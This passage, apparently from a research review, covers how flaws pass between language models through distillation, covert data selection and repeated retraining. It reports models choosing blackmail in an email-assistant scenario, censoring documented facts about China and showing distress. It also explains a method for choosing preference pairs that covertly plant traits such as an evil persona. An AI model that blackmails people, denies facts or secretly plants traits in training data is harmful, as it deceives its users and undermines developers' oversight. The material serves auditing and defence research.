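The search methods themselves weren't useless. In a separate test, Rosser and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then picked 6,000 examples to remove:

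| Method of choosing | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence through gradients | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Model that reads each example | 5,837 | 0% |

Filtering can therefore remove a flaw that comes from one distinct batch of bad data, but an assistant's ordinary habits apparently don't come from such a batch. When Rosser and colleagues trained Olmo 3 only on coding problems, it still developed a liberal lean and gave both sides of an argument. Its tendencies to use bold text and validate feelings were weaker, and it didn't refuse more often.

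They suspect that most of these habits were already present before SFT, as parts of an assistant character that almost any chat data can bring out. Olmo 3's mid-training included instructions and worked reasoning, much of it similar to the SFT data. When they started from the model before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings, but still less well than they had expected.

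The short training run also produced a poor assistant. Only 49% of its answers counted as at least partly usable, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3, so a habit could seem weaker just because the model was answering badly. Filtering might have a different effect in a full SFT run.

A habit already fixed in the base model would appear whichever teacher wrote the answers. Gemini's date doubt and blackmail depended on the teacher, so the Olmo explanation can't account for them by itself. It could still be partly right if a base model can produce many assistant characters and the teacher's answers determine which one emerges. Rosser and colleagues didn't replace Olmo's answers with another teacher's, so doing so might remove some of the habits that remained after filtering.

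### Subliminal learning and the other explanations

Google DeepMind began with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. For date doubt and blackmail, the experiments leave these standing or count against them as follows:

| Possible reason | Result |
|---|---|
| Milder examples of the trait escape the filter | Still possible |
| The student infers a general character from the answers, and the trait belongs to it | Still possible |
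| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what pretraining text taught it about Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, according to the team |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the student falls back on pretraining | Contradicted, because other answers to the same prompts removed the trait |
| The choice of prompts itself produces the trait | Contradicted for the same reason |
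| Pretraining fixes the trait whatever the later data | Contradicted for the same reason |

Explanations based on prompts remain possible for negative emotion. The team regards the gradual effect of random mixing as mild evidence for the general-character explanation, since each additional Gemini answer could make that character slightly more likely. But milder examples that the filter missed would also add up gradually, so the mixing results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

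The team's main argument against subliminal learning is that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, yet the traits passed between them. Laboratory results support this argument. Even a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher barely affected a Llama student, while 10,000 ordinary answers were enough to pass traits between the Gemini models. Engels and Nanda also point out that the students' scores didn't simply match the teachers'. This second argument is weaker, because transfer in the number experiments was also incomplete and varied from trait to trait.

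Both arguments apply to signals that depend on one network's accidental features. Associations that separately trained models share, such as the related words in Madl's experiments, could pass between models with different starting weights and still escape a filter. Even with the date prompts removed, the remaining Gemini answers might pass on doubt about the date through such associations.

Different starting weights don't guarantee that the two Gemini models are independent. Google built both and may well have pretrained them on much of the same text. Shared pretraining text made transfer somewhat more common among the OLMo models that Tang and colleagues tested. If Google also used a larger Gemini's outputs to pretrain Flash, as it used a larger model to train Gemma 3, Flash may already have been related to its teacher before the experiment began.

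Answers from Kimi and GLM, two models from other developers, mainly showed that Flash's base model could learn to behave differently. The study didn't train any student model from outside Google on Gemini's answers, so it can't show whether blackmail or doubt about the date would pass to a competitor's model. An open replication has since used teachers and students from different developers.

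## Experiments with ordinary text across model families

Google's experiments left open whether a flaw can pass to another company's model. Arthur Conmy tested this in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026), using teachers and students from different developers. According to *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), he found that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship can pass between models through distillation, even after a filter removes the examples that obviously display them.

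In each experiment, Conmy drew 20,000 prompts in the same proportions as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, had a teacher model answer them, and trained a student on the answers with LoRA, usually in a single pass. The teacher and student always had different base models, so signals specific to one network's weights are unlikely to explain any trait that transferred. For the first trait, the teacher's answers cost about $3 and a training run about $30, so other researchers can afford to check the work.

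| Trait | Teacher | Student | Result after training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (0 to 10) | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.68, with filtering | Lower with Llama 3.1 70B as teacher |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super | 25.8% | 4.7% untrained |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0–1% | 93–100% for the teacher |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B | Llama-3.2-3B | 1 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 untrained |
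| Denying documented facts about China | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | About 35%, with filtering | About 1% untrained |

Censorship replaces date doubt, the third trait in Google's study. Conmy looked for date doubt in eleven Google models and found none in 704 answers. He had included three recent Gemini models because he expected them to show it, so his test of 64 documents per model may have been too weak.

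### Gemma's distress in a Qwen model

Conmy measured negative emotion with the 0-to-10 test from *Gemma Needs Help*, which Google's team also used. Before training the student, Conmy had another model read the 20,000 examples and remove every one in which the prompt or the answer scored 1 or more. That removed 1,011 examples, but the student still scored 0.68, clearly above a student trained on the answers of Llama 3.1 70B.

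A score of 0.68 is low, and most of the student's negative replies rated only 1 or 2, about the level of a mild apology. The student's replies were also much less negative than its teacher's. A few student replies were stranger, and one student trained on filtered data wrote, "My mind is going around the drain."

A stricter filter lowered the score only to 0.63. Conmy ran the judge three times and removed every example that any of those runs had flagged, which almost doubled the deletions to 1,988. The results of individual training runs overlapped with those for the single filter. Of the 977 extra examples, 93% never rated above 2, so the first pass had not missed many openly desperate answers. Some students wrote longer replies, but that doesn't explain the difference either. When Conmy divided the total emotion by the number of characters written, every Gemma-trained student still scored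 higher than the Llama-trained one.

This differs from Google's result, where negative emotion stayed about the same whichever teacher wrote the answers. Gemma 3 27B, one of the most distressed models known, may have been a stronger source of distress than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash's base model may also have had less room to get worse, since it showed a fair amount of distress even after training on Olmo's data. No experiment has yet used both teachers to train the same student.

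Conmy also tested an explanation that Google's team had considered for Gemini. The Qwen student might have come to believe it was Gemma and then behaved the way its pretraining text described Google's models.

To check, Conmy removed every answer that contained one of six names linked to Google's models, such as "Gemma", "Bard" or "DeepMind", and trained a new student. When asked questions such as "Who are you?", it no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it expressed as much distress as before. These students made 12 passes through the data instead of one. The dates also make the explanation less likely, because Alibaba released the Qwen base model in late February 2026, before *Gemma Needs Help* came out in March. The base model's training data could still have included more general remarks about unhappy Google models, and the model might connect Gemma's way of writing with a distressed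 character even when it doesn't identify itself as Gemma. The experiment rules out only the simple version of the explanation, in which the student must believe it is Gemma to express distress.

### Blackmail in one student out of three

To test for blackmail, Conmy used Anthropic's version of the story about the email assistant, in which the model reasons privately and then sends emails. He reports mainly on a variant that gives the model the goal of serving American interests, which events then conflict with. Gemma 4 31B blackmails someone in nearly every run.

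Its answers had no such effect on the Qwen base model. In 90 runs per condition, the student used blackmail at most 1% of the time. In one run it filed the emails about the affair under "Personal—Ignore" and sent a single message warning a colleague about the strategic implications.

The small Llama student's failure is less informative, because a model that can't follow the scenario gives little evidence about whether it would blackmail anyone. Conmy's training service couldn't give Llama a private reasoning channel or an email tool, so he had to improvise both in plain text. In his first attempt, the student wrote up to 80 emails in the names of various characters and never sent one as Alex, the assistant it was supposed to be. A stricter format fixed that, but 28 of 60 responses then turned into gibberish.

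Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super is much larger, with 120 billion parameters, and had already gone through chat training. It chose blackmail in 7 of 150 test runs before Conmy trained it on Gemma's answers, and in 116 of 450 afterward. The rates for the three training runs were between 21% and 31%. Almost all of the increase came in the variant with the conflicting goal. Even when the trained model decided against blackmail, its reasoning sometimes included the option of using the affair as leverage.

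It is unclear why Nemotron picked up the habit and Qwen didn't. Conmy found that both students called the email tool inconsistently and engaged with the story, which is evidence against the explanation that chat training made Nemotron better at using tools and following the scenario. Nemotron occasionally blackmailed before the experiment, so Gemma's answers may have strengthened an existing tendency. If so, training on a competitor's text could make a rare flaw in a developer's own model common.

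Conmy then repeated Google's comparison of deleting prompts and replacing answers. A model identified 844 of the 20,000 prompts as role-play. Deleting them left the blackmail rate at 26.2%. When he kept the prompts but replaced Gemma's answers with those of Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model that blackmails in 2% of runs, the rate fell to 8.7%.

This second student still learned from Gemma on about 96% of its prompts and trained on as many examples as the first, so it partly controls for the effect of fine-tuning itself, which might have made Nemotron less scrupulous no matter who wrote the answers. The repair worked across developers as it had inside Google, though it left the rate somewhat above Nemotron's original 4.7%. The repair also depended on a clue from the earlier study, where Engels had come across role-play by training on separate parts of the data and noticing that one part had a large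 effect. Conmy doubts he would have guessed the connection, and thinks finding such related but different behaviour may be hard to automate.

### Denials about China from answers on other subjects

The censorship experiment asked models about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The questions and a set of documented facts came from an earlier study by Casademunt and colleagues. For each answer, a judge model measured the share of those facts that the tested model denied. Refusing to answer did not count as denial. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of the facts, more than any other model in Conmy's comparison.

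Qwen's own base model already censored its answers, so Conmy chose Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the student. Before it was trained on Qwen's answers, Llama denied about 1% of the facts. Conmy had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 search Qwen's 20,000 answers for anything sensitive to China and remove it, but it flagged only four examples. A student trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the facts.

Four examples in 20,000 probably wouldn't have mattered even if they had stayed in. The student must have learned something from Qwen's other answers that it then applied to China. It may have learned how Qwen handles politics in general. Conmy mentions that Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente, who have begun follow-up experiments, suspect this kind of political material. For example, a topic filter for China would miss an answer about protests elsewhere that treats the government's account as settled,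 but a student could easily learn to treat Tiananmen the same way.

This time Conmy made the repair by adding data. He wrote 660 prompts about China with the help of a program and mixed them into the original set, where they made up just over 3% of the data. When Qwen answered the added prompts, the student's denial rate rose to 48%, about the same as Qwen's own. When Gemma 3 27B answered them honestly, the rate fell to about 5%, near that of the honest models he used as a baseline.

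Conmy calls this kind of repair "whack-a-mole". It fixes the answers about China without removing whatever else the student learned from Qwen's text, and a developer has to know about the flaw before it can write the prompts. A flaw may also be easier to see in one language than in another. M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, answered these questions surprisingly honestly in English, but much less honestly when Conmy translated them into Mandarin. A developer who vetted M3 as a teacher only in English would have overestimated its honesty.

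### How far Conmy's results reach

The results show that a flaw that nobody planted can pass from one developer's model to another's through ordinary answers, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Each trait transferred in only one pair of models, and blackmail failed to transfer in two others. Conmy picked Nemotron after Qwen had shown no effect, and he picked Llama for the censorship test because Qwen's base model already had the trait. Both choices were sensible, but they made finding transfer more likely. He also trained each student on a single teacher's answers, whereas a commercial training set mixes many sources.

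Conmy's training method probably also favoured transfer. He used LoRA with a high learning rate, and LoRA can amplify hidden transfer through prose as well as numbers. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on filtered everyday answers from a teacher with a planted preference for Catholicism. When asked directly, students named Catholicism in 54% of answers with a rank-8 LoRA, 26% with rank 256 and 14% with full fine-tuning. Conmy's transfer rates might be similarly lower in a developer's usual pipeline, though Google's own pipeline did pass on blackmail and doubt about the date.

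The students' earlier training also seems to have included chat transcripts, since Qwen3.5-9B-Base calls itself Qwen more often than any other base model that Conmy knows of. Conmy published the work informally on a web forum and used AI models to score all three traits. But he released his code and the trained models, and changing the order of the data or the LoRA's random starting values made little difference in the distress experiment.

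Other researchers have planted preferences in models and found the same contrast between prose and numbers. Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that preferences cross between model families through ordinary text, but seldom through number sequences. Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, likewise found that influence reaches a different model more readily through natural language than through numbers.

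### Choosing data to carry a trait

In all the experiments so far, the teacher writes the text. In February 2026, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* by Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait just by choosing among texts that others wrote. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from an ordinary preference dataset, such as Olmo 3's, which pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

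The method needs a teacher model and a standing instruction that describes the trait, such as "You really love owls." It gives each pair of answers a score:

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Here p is the prompt, r⁺ the preferred answer, r⁻ the rejected answer and s the instruction. P is the probability that the teacher assigns to the whole answer. The first bracket measures how strongly the teacher favours the preferred answer when it has the instruction, and the second measures the same thing without the instruction. The score is therefore how much the instruction strengthens the teacher's agreement with the dataset.

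Suppose a user asks for ideas for a free evening. The preferred answer suggests a walk in the woods, and the rejected one suggests a film. Without the instruction to love owls, the teacher assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one. With the instruction, it assigns three times the probability. The score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. If the instruction had made the two answers equally probable, the score would have been log 1 − log 2, or about −0.69. In either case, the developer of the dataset would see no mention of owls.

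The researchers adjust the scores for answer length, because longer answers produce larger differences, and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. They then train a student on these pairs without the instruction. In one demonstration, the teacher was instructed to reply in Spanish, and the student began to reply in Spanish even though the dataset contained none. Aden-Ali and colleagues also produced preferences for animals and the persona of an evil ruler, and report that the effects carry over to students from other model families.

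This method required no new text. Developers often use one model to score or select training data for another, and a record of who wrote the data would not list the model that selected it. Selection could therefore link two model lineages even if people had written every answer. In the experiments, the researchers deliberately chose the pairs to produce a trait. A developer's quality filter would have a different aim, so it remains an open question how much it would pass on the filtering model's traits by accident.

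### Why the same pairs affect unrelated models

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified picture of a language model. They assume that two lists of numbers, or vectors, are enough to approximate the log probability of any answer. One vector, φ(s), depends only on the instruction, and the other, ψ(p, r), depends only on the prompt and the answer:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

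The dot stands for the inner product. Each vector has around 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts. Earlier measurements on several modern models support the approximation, and its error shrinks steadily as the vectors get longer.

Writing φ(∅) for the vector of an empty instruction, the effect of the instruction to love owls is the difference v = φ(s) − φ(∅). Substituting the approximation into the score gives

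w ≈ v · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]

A high score means that the difference between the two answers points partly in the owl direction. Most pairs have no meaningful connection with owls, but nearly all lean slightly toward or away from that direction. If each of 25,000 selected pairs contributes 0.01 in the owl direction, the total is 250. If contributions of the same size had random signs, they would largely cancel, typically leaving about 0.01 × √25,000, or 1.6. Selecting pairs that lean the same way makes their tiny contributions add up to a large effect, and the trained student behaves somewhat as if it had received the instruction.

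The argument so far concerns only the teacher. In lecture notes that share the paper's title, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) spell out the further assumption that extends it to other models. The vectors ψ for prompts and answers must be roughly the same across the models, and fine-tuning must leave them mostly unchanged while it shifts the model's default φ(∅). A pair that leans towards owls in the teacher then also leans towards owls in a student with another architecture, and the effects of the same 25,000 pairs add up in both.

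There is some reason to expect such agreement. Syla and Li report that the simple structure is absent from a network with random weights and emerges during pretraining, and that some of its regularities are consistent across models. This fits with Madl's finding that separately trained models group the same words together. Models trained on similar text learn to associate woods with owls, whatever their initial weights.

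But the assumption predicts too much transfer if it holds for every kind of text. Syla and Li use the same reasoning to explain why number sequences pass on a love of owls. If the vectors for number sequences were also the same in all models, a Qwen teacher's numbers should affect a Llama student nearly as much as a Qwen student, but their effect on Llama is faint. The shared structure seems to cover ordinary language much better than lists of numbers, which we would expect if models learn it from the associations in human text.

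*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes another test across model families. Hu, Koyejo and Potts used the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to score 740,000 preference pairs. They selected 25,000 pairs for flattery, using an instruction to agree with the user no matter what, and another 25,000 for misalignment, using an instruction to be evil and to want humans to suffer. They then trained five models on each set: the same small OLMo, a larger one from the next OLMo generation, a Llama, a Qwen and Rnj-1-Instruct. The selected pairs increased the intended trait more than a random selection from the same dataset did, which shows that a small model can pick data that changes several larger ones.

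As with number sequences, transfer depends on how the developer trains the student. Feng and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model increased transfer from selected pairs. Their low-rank students acquired the trait more strongly than fully fine-tuned ones, while *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that transfer from such pairs grew with rank. For now, developers have no setting they can rely on to block transfer.

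### Recovering the trait from the data

If an instruction affects the data a model writes, someone might be able to recover the instruction from the data. In September 2026, Hu and his co-authors published SALVE, a method for doing this. It relies on how well the same model, with its weights fixed, predicts the data when given a candidate instruction. As in training on sampled text, the expected error is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source of the data, so no candidate can do better than the true instruction.

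Trying every possible instruction is out of the question, so SALVE takes a detour:

1. It replaces the instruction with 128 freely adjustable vectors and trains only these until the model predicts the data as well as possible. The result works like an instruction but doesn't correspond to any words.
2. It asks the same model to state its instruction in plain language.
3. It builds up this statement sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds it extends the four best drafts in 16 ways each, tests all 64 on a sample of the data, and keeps the four that predict it best.

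The last step is necessary because the model often replies with something generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

The method recovered 20 instructions from number sequences generated by Qwen teachers that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 named the right animal. One from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". An older method that also has the model put trained vectors into words got 17 right. Seven methods that search for the text more directly never named the animal. Several of them found gibberish that predicted the numbers fairly well, so training error alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is readable.

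Two Llama 3 models hardly acquired their own teachers' animal preferences through ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' numbers, but SALVE recovered the preferences from the same numbers. The Llama students did acquire them when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's standing instruction, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens. The weak results between different bases in the number experiments therefore don't prove that the data were harmless, because another training recipe might have transferred the preferences.

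Preference data are a harder test of the method because the model reading the data may not be the one that selected them. Each of the five students searched for an instruction that explained the selected pairs. A second model read the instruction and made five guesses about how training on the data might change behaviour, and a third judged whether any guess matched the trait. For almost every student, at least one of three searches produced an instruction that usually led to a correct guess. Instructions found from randomly chosen pairs almost never did. From the flattery data, the larger OLMo produced a text that promised only nice comments but also described its speaker as very judgmental about carbs. From the misalignment data, Qwen produced a text about a powerful entity that spreads misery, switching into Chinese halfway through.

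An auditor who didn't already know the trait would have to decide which of three such texts to believe, and which part of each. The mathematical guarantee also assumes unlimited, unfiltered data written by the same model, so it doesn't cover these cross-model cases. Hu and his co-authors tested only datasets they knew contained a trait, and they warn that a single instruction may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. Gemma's distress and Qwen's censorship didn't come from a one-line instruction. Still, SALVE can find a trait in data mixed with unrelated examples, and a developer could run it on a purchased dataset before training on it.

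Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda pursue the same goal with filtered everyday answers. They compare answers from a teacher that has a planted trait to answers from a clean teacher. In November 2026 they reported that their method, GradDiff, identifies the trait without the researchers specifying what to look for. They chose a planted trait as practice for naturally occurring ones, such as those Conmy studied, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

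### Faint meaning and the word "subliminal"

Draganov and colleagues gave the name "phantom transfer" to transfer through filtered everyday answers. In *Phantom transfer works via extremely subtle semantic cues* (2026), Casademunt, de la Fuente, Engels and Conmy argue that if a model from another family can put a hidden trait into words, perhaps the trait was never entirely hidden. According to Feng and colleagues' account of this reply, faint traces of meaning left in the answers explain how the preference passes between model families.

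For instance, if the teacher is fond of the United Kingdom, the filter may miss answers that mention rain a little too often or use fish and chips as an example of a meal. Conmy cites work by Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia which suggests that the filters overlook such associations. Thousands of these answers could together make a student fond of the country too, just as the selected preference pairs add up, even if no single answer would persuade a reader that its author loves Britain.

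Feng and colleagues tested the reply on the Catholicism data. They listed words that hint at the religion without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found one of them in about one example in 200. Then they gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash a sample of the data, which had already passed an OpenAI judge model, with the same instructions. Gemini rejected about half of the examples with a listed word and 2% of the others. In 10,000 examples, that would be about 25 rejections with a listed word and 200 without, so the word list caught only a small part of what Gemini rejected.

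They also had the same teacher write a new set of answers and used Gemini as the filter from the start. With a rank-1 LoRA, students trained on this set named Catholicism about half as often as before, and the reduction was larger at rank 256. The better filter therefore removed some of what carried the trait, which supports Casademunt and her co-authors. The rest might come from fainter cues that Gemini also missed, or from something that has no meaning to any reader. One training run per setting isn't enough to tell which.

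Some of Conmy's findings fit the reply better than others. Qwen's general political answers could well contain cues to its views on China, and the connection between role-play and blackmail is obvious in hindsight. The distress is harder to explain, because doubling the number of deleted examples barely changed the student. Perhaps the cues are in Gemma's general manner, which is present in all its answers, so a filter can't remove them by deleting particular examples.

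Writers disagree about what counts as "subliminal" learning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, used the term for transfer between model families and attributed the effect to subtle links between words that are consistent across models. A commenter argued that the term should be reserved for effects that don't transfer between models, and proposed "subtle generalization" for those that do. Syla and Li use "subliminal" more broadly, for any large, unexpected change in one area from data that seem to teach another.

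In psychology, "subliminal" has another sense. According to Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), a subliminal stimulus is one that people could normally interpret but that falls below the threshold of conscious perception. By that standard, text that mentions rain and fish and chips unusually often is a better example than the owl numbers, which people can't interpret at all. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing signals that people can read from signals that only affect models. They call it leakage when a signal of the latter kind becomes partly readable, for example through a choice of words that a careful reader could explain afterwards.

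The commenter's narrower usage is useful in practice because the two kinds of signal call for different precautions. A developer can largely avoid a signal tied to one network's weights by choosing a teacher with a different base model. This doesn't protect against associations that most models have learned from the same human writing, which can spread from a single dataset to many developers' models. These associations do leave traces in the text, however, and another company's model can check for them, as Gemini did for the answers about Catholicism. That model is likely to miss any association that it learned to treat as normal in its own training.

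## Experiments over many generations of models

The experiments so far follow a trait through one step, from a teacher to its student. In practice, the student may teach another model, whose text trains a third. If each step halved a flaw, ten steps would leave about a thousandth of it, and only close descendants of the flawed model would have much of it. If each step preserved the flaw, one developer's mistake could keep reaching new models for years.

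### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo and colleagues extended the owl experiment to chains of ten students. They fine-tuned the teacher, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls, using 90 answers that all named the owl. The teacher then wrote 30,000 number lists, as in the single-step experiment, and the first student, a fresh copy of the original Qwen model, trained on the lists that passed the filter. Each student wrote the lists for the next, which was also a fresh copy, so only the teacher trained on text about owls.

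The researchers asked every model 20 new questions that required choosing an animal, such as which wild animal it would like to observe for an hour. They asked each question three times to every teacher and student and 15 times to the untrained Qwen model, then counted the answers that mentioned an owl. None of the untrained model's 300 answers mentioned one, while every answer from the teachers of all three chains did. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and to 21.1% in the tenth.

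The rate of owl mentions fell by far the most at the first step, which was also the only one that switched the training data from owl text to numbers. Each later step kept about 90% of the previous rate on average, and the losses got smaller over time. If every step had lost the same proportion as the first, only about 0.3% of the tenth generation's answers would have mentioned owls. Ten generations are too few to determine whether the rate is slowly approaching zero or levelling off above it.

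### A preference that disappears from the answers

Nief and colleagues had already found that a student's preference can depend on the default introduction, or system prompt, that Qwen models receive. When Vo and colleagues removed this prompt, their tenth-generation students did not mention owls in any of 180 answers.

A measure based on the students' activations still detected the preference. For each teacher, the researchers averaged the differences between its activations and the untrained model's on requests to pick an animal. They combined the resulting vectors from two teachers into one direction and measured how far the students in the third chain had moved along it. The direction came from other chains, so it couldn't simply reflect peculiarities of the students' own teacher.

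| Model | Default introduction | Answers that mention an owl | Internal measure, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Generation 1 | Yes | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| Generation 10 | Yes | 21.1% | 56–58% |
| Teachers | No | 75–87% | 100% |
| Generation 10 | No | 0% | 26–29% |

Even without the introduction, the measure was positive on all 20 questions in all three chains. The shift in activations that it detected could also produce the behaviour. When the researchers added the tenth-generation students' own shift to the untrained model, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers without the introduction. Shifts from students in two control chains, one of which had no owl-loving teacher, never had this effect.

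A behavioural test therefore shows only whether a trait appears under the test's conditions. Auditors should at least repeat their tests with the introduction used in training, if they can find out what it was. Vo and colleagues didn't continue any chain from a student that never mentioned owls, so it is also unknown whether such a student could still pass the preference on.

The internal measure can't yet replace behavioural tests. Vo and colleagues built it from teachers they knew to love owls, but an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no such teachers. A positive reading also doesn't identify the trait by itself, because a control direction made from two sets of questions about dolphins gave positive readings in the owl students.

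### Limits of the owl chains

Every generation restarted from the same base model, which is the most favourable condition for hidden transfer. The experiments therefore can't show what would happen if a Llama model came after a Qwen model in the chain.

The researchers also chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their numbers passed the filter. Eight teachers trained by the same recipe with different random seeds all named the owl every time, but the share of their data that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. At the low end, only 444 examples were left. When the researchers cut another teacher's data to that size, its student named the owl 3.9% of the time instead of 36.7% on a separate set of questions. With two other LoRA settings, the filter removed most of the teachers' data and the first students hardly mentioned owls. A chain that started with a randomly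 chosen teacher might well have ended at the first step.

The teachers' love of owls was so strong that they mentioned owls in nearly every answer, even when the question didn't ask them to name a favourite animal. Few accidental flaws are so pervasive. A love of owls is also harmless, and none of the chains carried a dangerous flaw.

### Traits passed on through ordinary text

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran similar chains with ordinary text in which anyone could see the trait. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They planted seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, a habit of giving risky financial advice and a mystical tone they call "bliss". In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's answers to questions about personal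 dilemmas. A judge model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

Most traits held steady or faded. With enough examples, bliss lasted for 20 generations without growing stronger. When the models wrote free-standing documents instead of answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

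The growth that did occur was hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but almost disappeared when that model had trained on 26. Roe and colleagues repeated the settings in which traits had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original first model, but in only 1 of 170 runs that retrained it. Models with a growing trait usually also wrote worse, and one eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

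A trait visible in the text can thus survive at full strength, whereas the owl preference kept weakening as it passed through numbers. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different traits and measures. The visible traits would also be easier to filter out.

Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The answers often stayed coherent as the traits grew stronger. Each model started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer that predecessor's answers to the original model's. When each model started from the original weights instead, nearly all the growth disappeared.

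Roe and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how many rounds of preference training they build on top of one another. Traits seem to grow only when changes accumulate from round to round and training keeps pushing the model away from the original. When the team repeatedly trained one model on its own documents, no trait grew, even though the team never reset the model's weights.

A company that regularly updates a chatbot using its users' ratings may meet both conditions. Flattery is an obvious candidate because users tend to rate it highly. The experiment probably exaggerates the pressure, since it assumes that users always prefer the latest model's answers. It also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait.

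### Loss of variety and inherited flaws

Much of the earlier research on chains of models concerned a different problem, model collapse, in which models degenerate after training on their predecessors' output. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events in the original data disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed.

Sampling helps explain why. If a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000 and a model writes 10,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If none does, a new model trained only on those sentences can't learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

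*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) describes replacing all earlier data with each generation's output as impractical. Real developers reuse old data and add to it. A simple example shows how much this helps. Suppose each "model" is just an estimate of an average, such as mean sentence length. The first batch of data comes from people, and every later batch comes from the latest model.

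- If each batch replaces the one before, every batch adds its full random error. After ten batches, the variance of the estimate is ten times what it was after the first.
- If the developer keeps every batch, the tenth is only a tenth of the data and adds a hundredth as much variance as the first. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55 times the original variance. However many batches follow, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

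Vu and colleagues cite later work which claims that this bound applies to all models.

By 2026, most researchers accepted that enough real data prevents collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) lists proofs for many kinds of simple model and concludes that collapse tends to occur when models train without enough real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable only when models train exclusively on synthetic data. But *Context Collapse* cites a result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

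The remedies also assume, according to *SynthSentry* (2026), that a developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text or has correct labels. A developer who trains on pages scraped from the web may meet none of these conditions.

Collapse can look quite different from an inherited flaw. In the invoice example from the background section, a model adds the tax twice if a discount is combined with a foreign currency. A collapsed model might be unable to handle such invoices because they are rare, while a model that inherited the flaw would process them fluently and still add the tax twice. Measures of variety or general quality could reveal the collapse but miss the inherited flaw. Both can occur in the same chain, and in two of the three owl chains the students' answers became less varied.

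Keeping old data is also a weaker defence against an inherited flaw. In the example of the average, suppose the second batch comes from a model with a consistent bias of one unit. If the developer keeps both batches, the estimate shifts by half a unit. Every later batch then comes from a model with that half-unit error, so the error never shrinks, even though the original human data remain. If each generation's data were instead half fresh human text and half output from the latest model, the bias would halve every time. Language models are far more complicated than averages, but the example shows why a proof that collapse is avoidable doesn't settle whether flaws persist.

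### How much of the web models have written

New text written by humans is becoming harder to separate from the rest of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

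A survey from a month earlier, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), gives a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages. Like Visokay and colleagues, Bestvater's team used Common Crawl and the detector Open Pangram. But they reported the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay's team corrected for the pages that detectors miss or wrongly flag, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The survey's restriction to English can't explain the gap, because Visokay's team found model-written text to be more common in English than in other languages.

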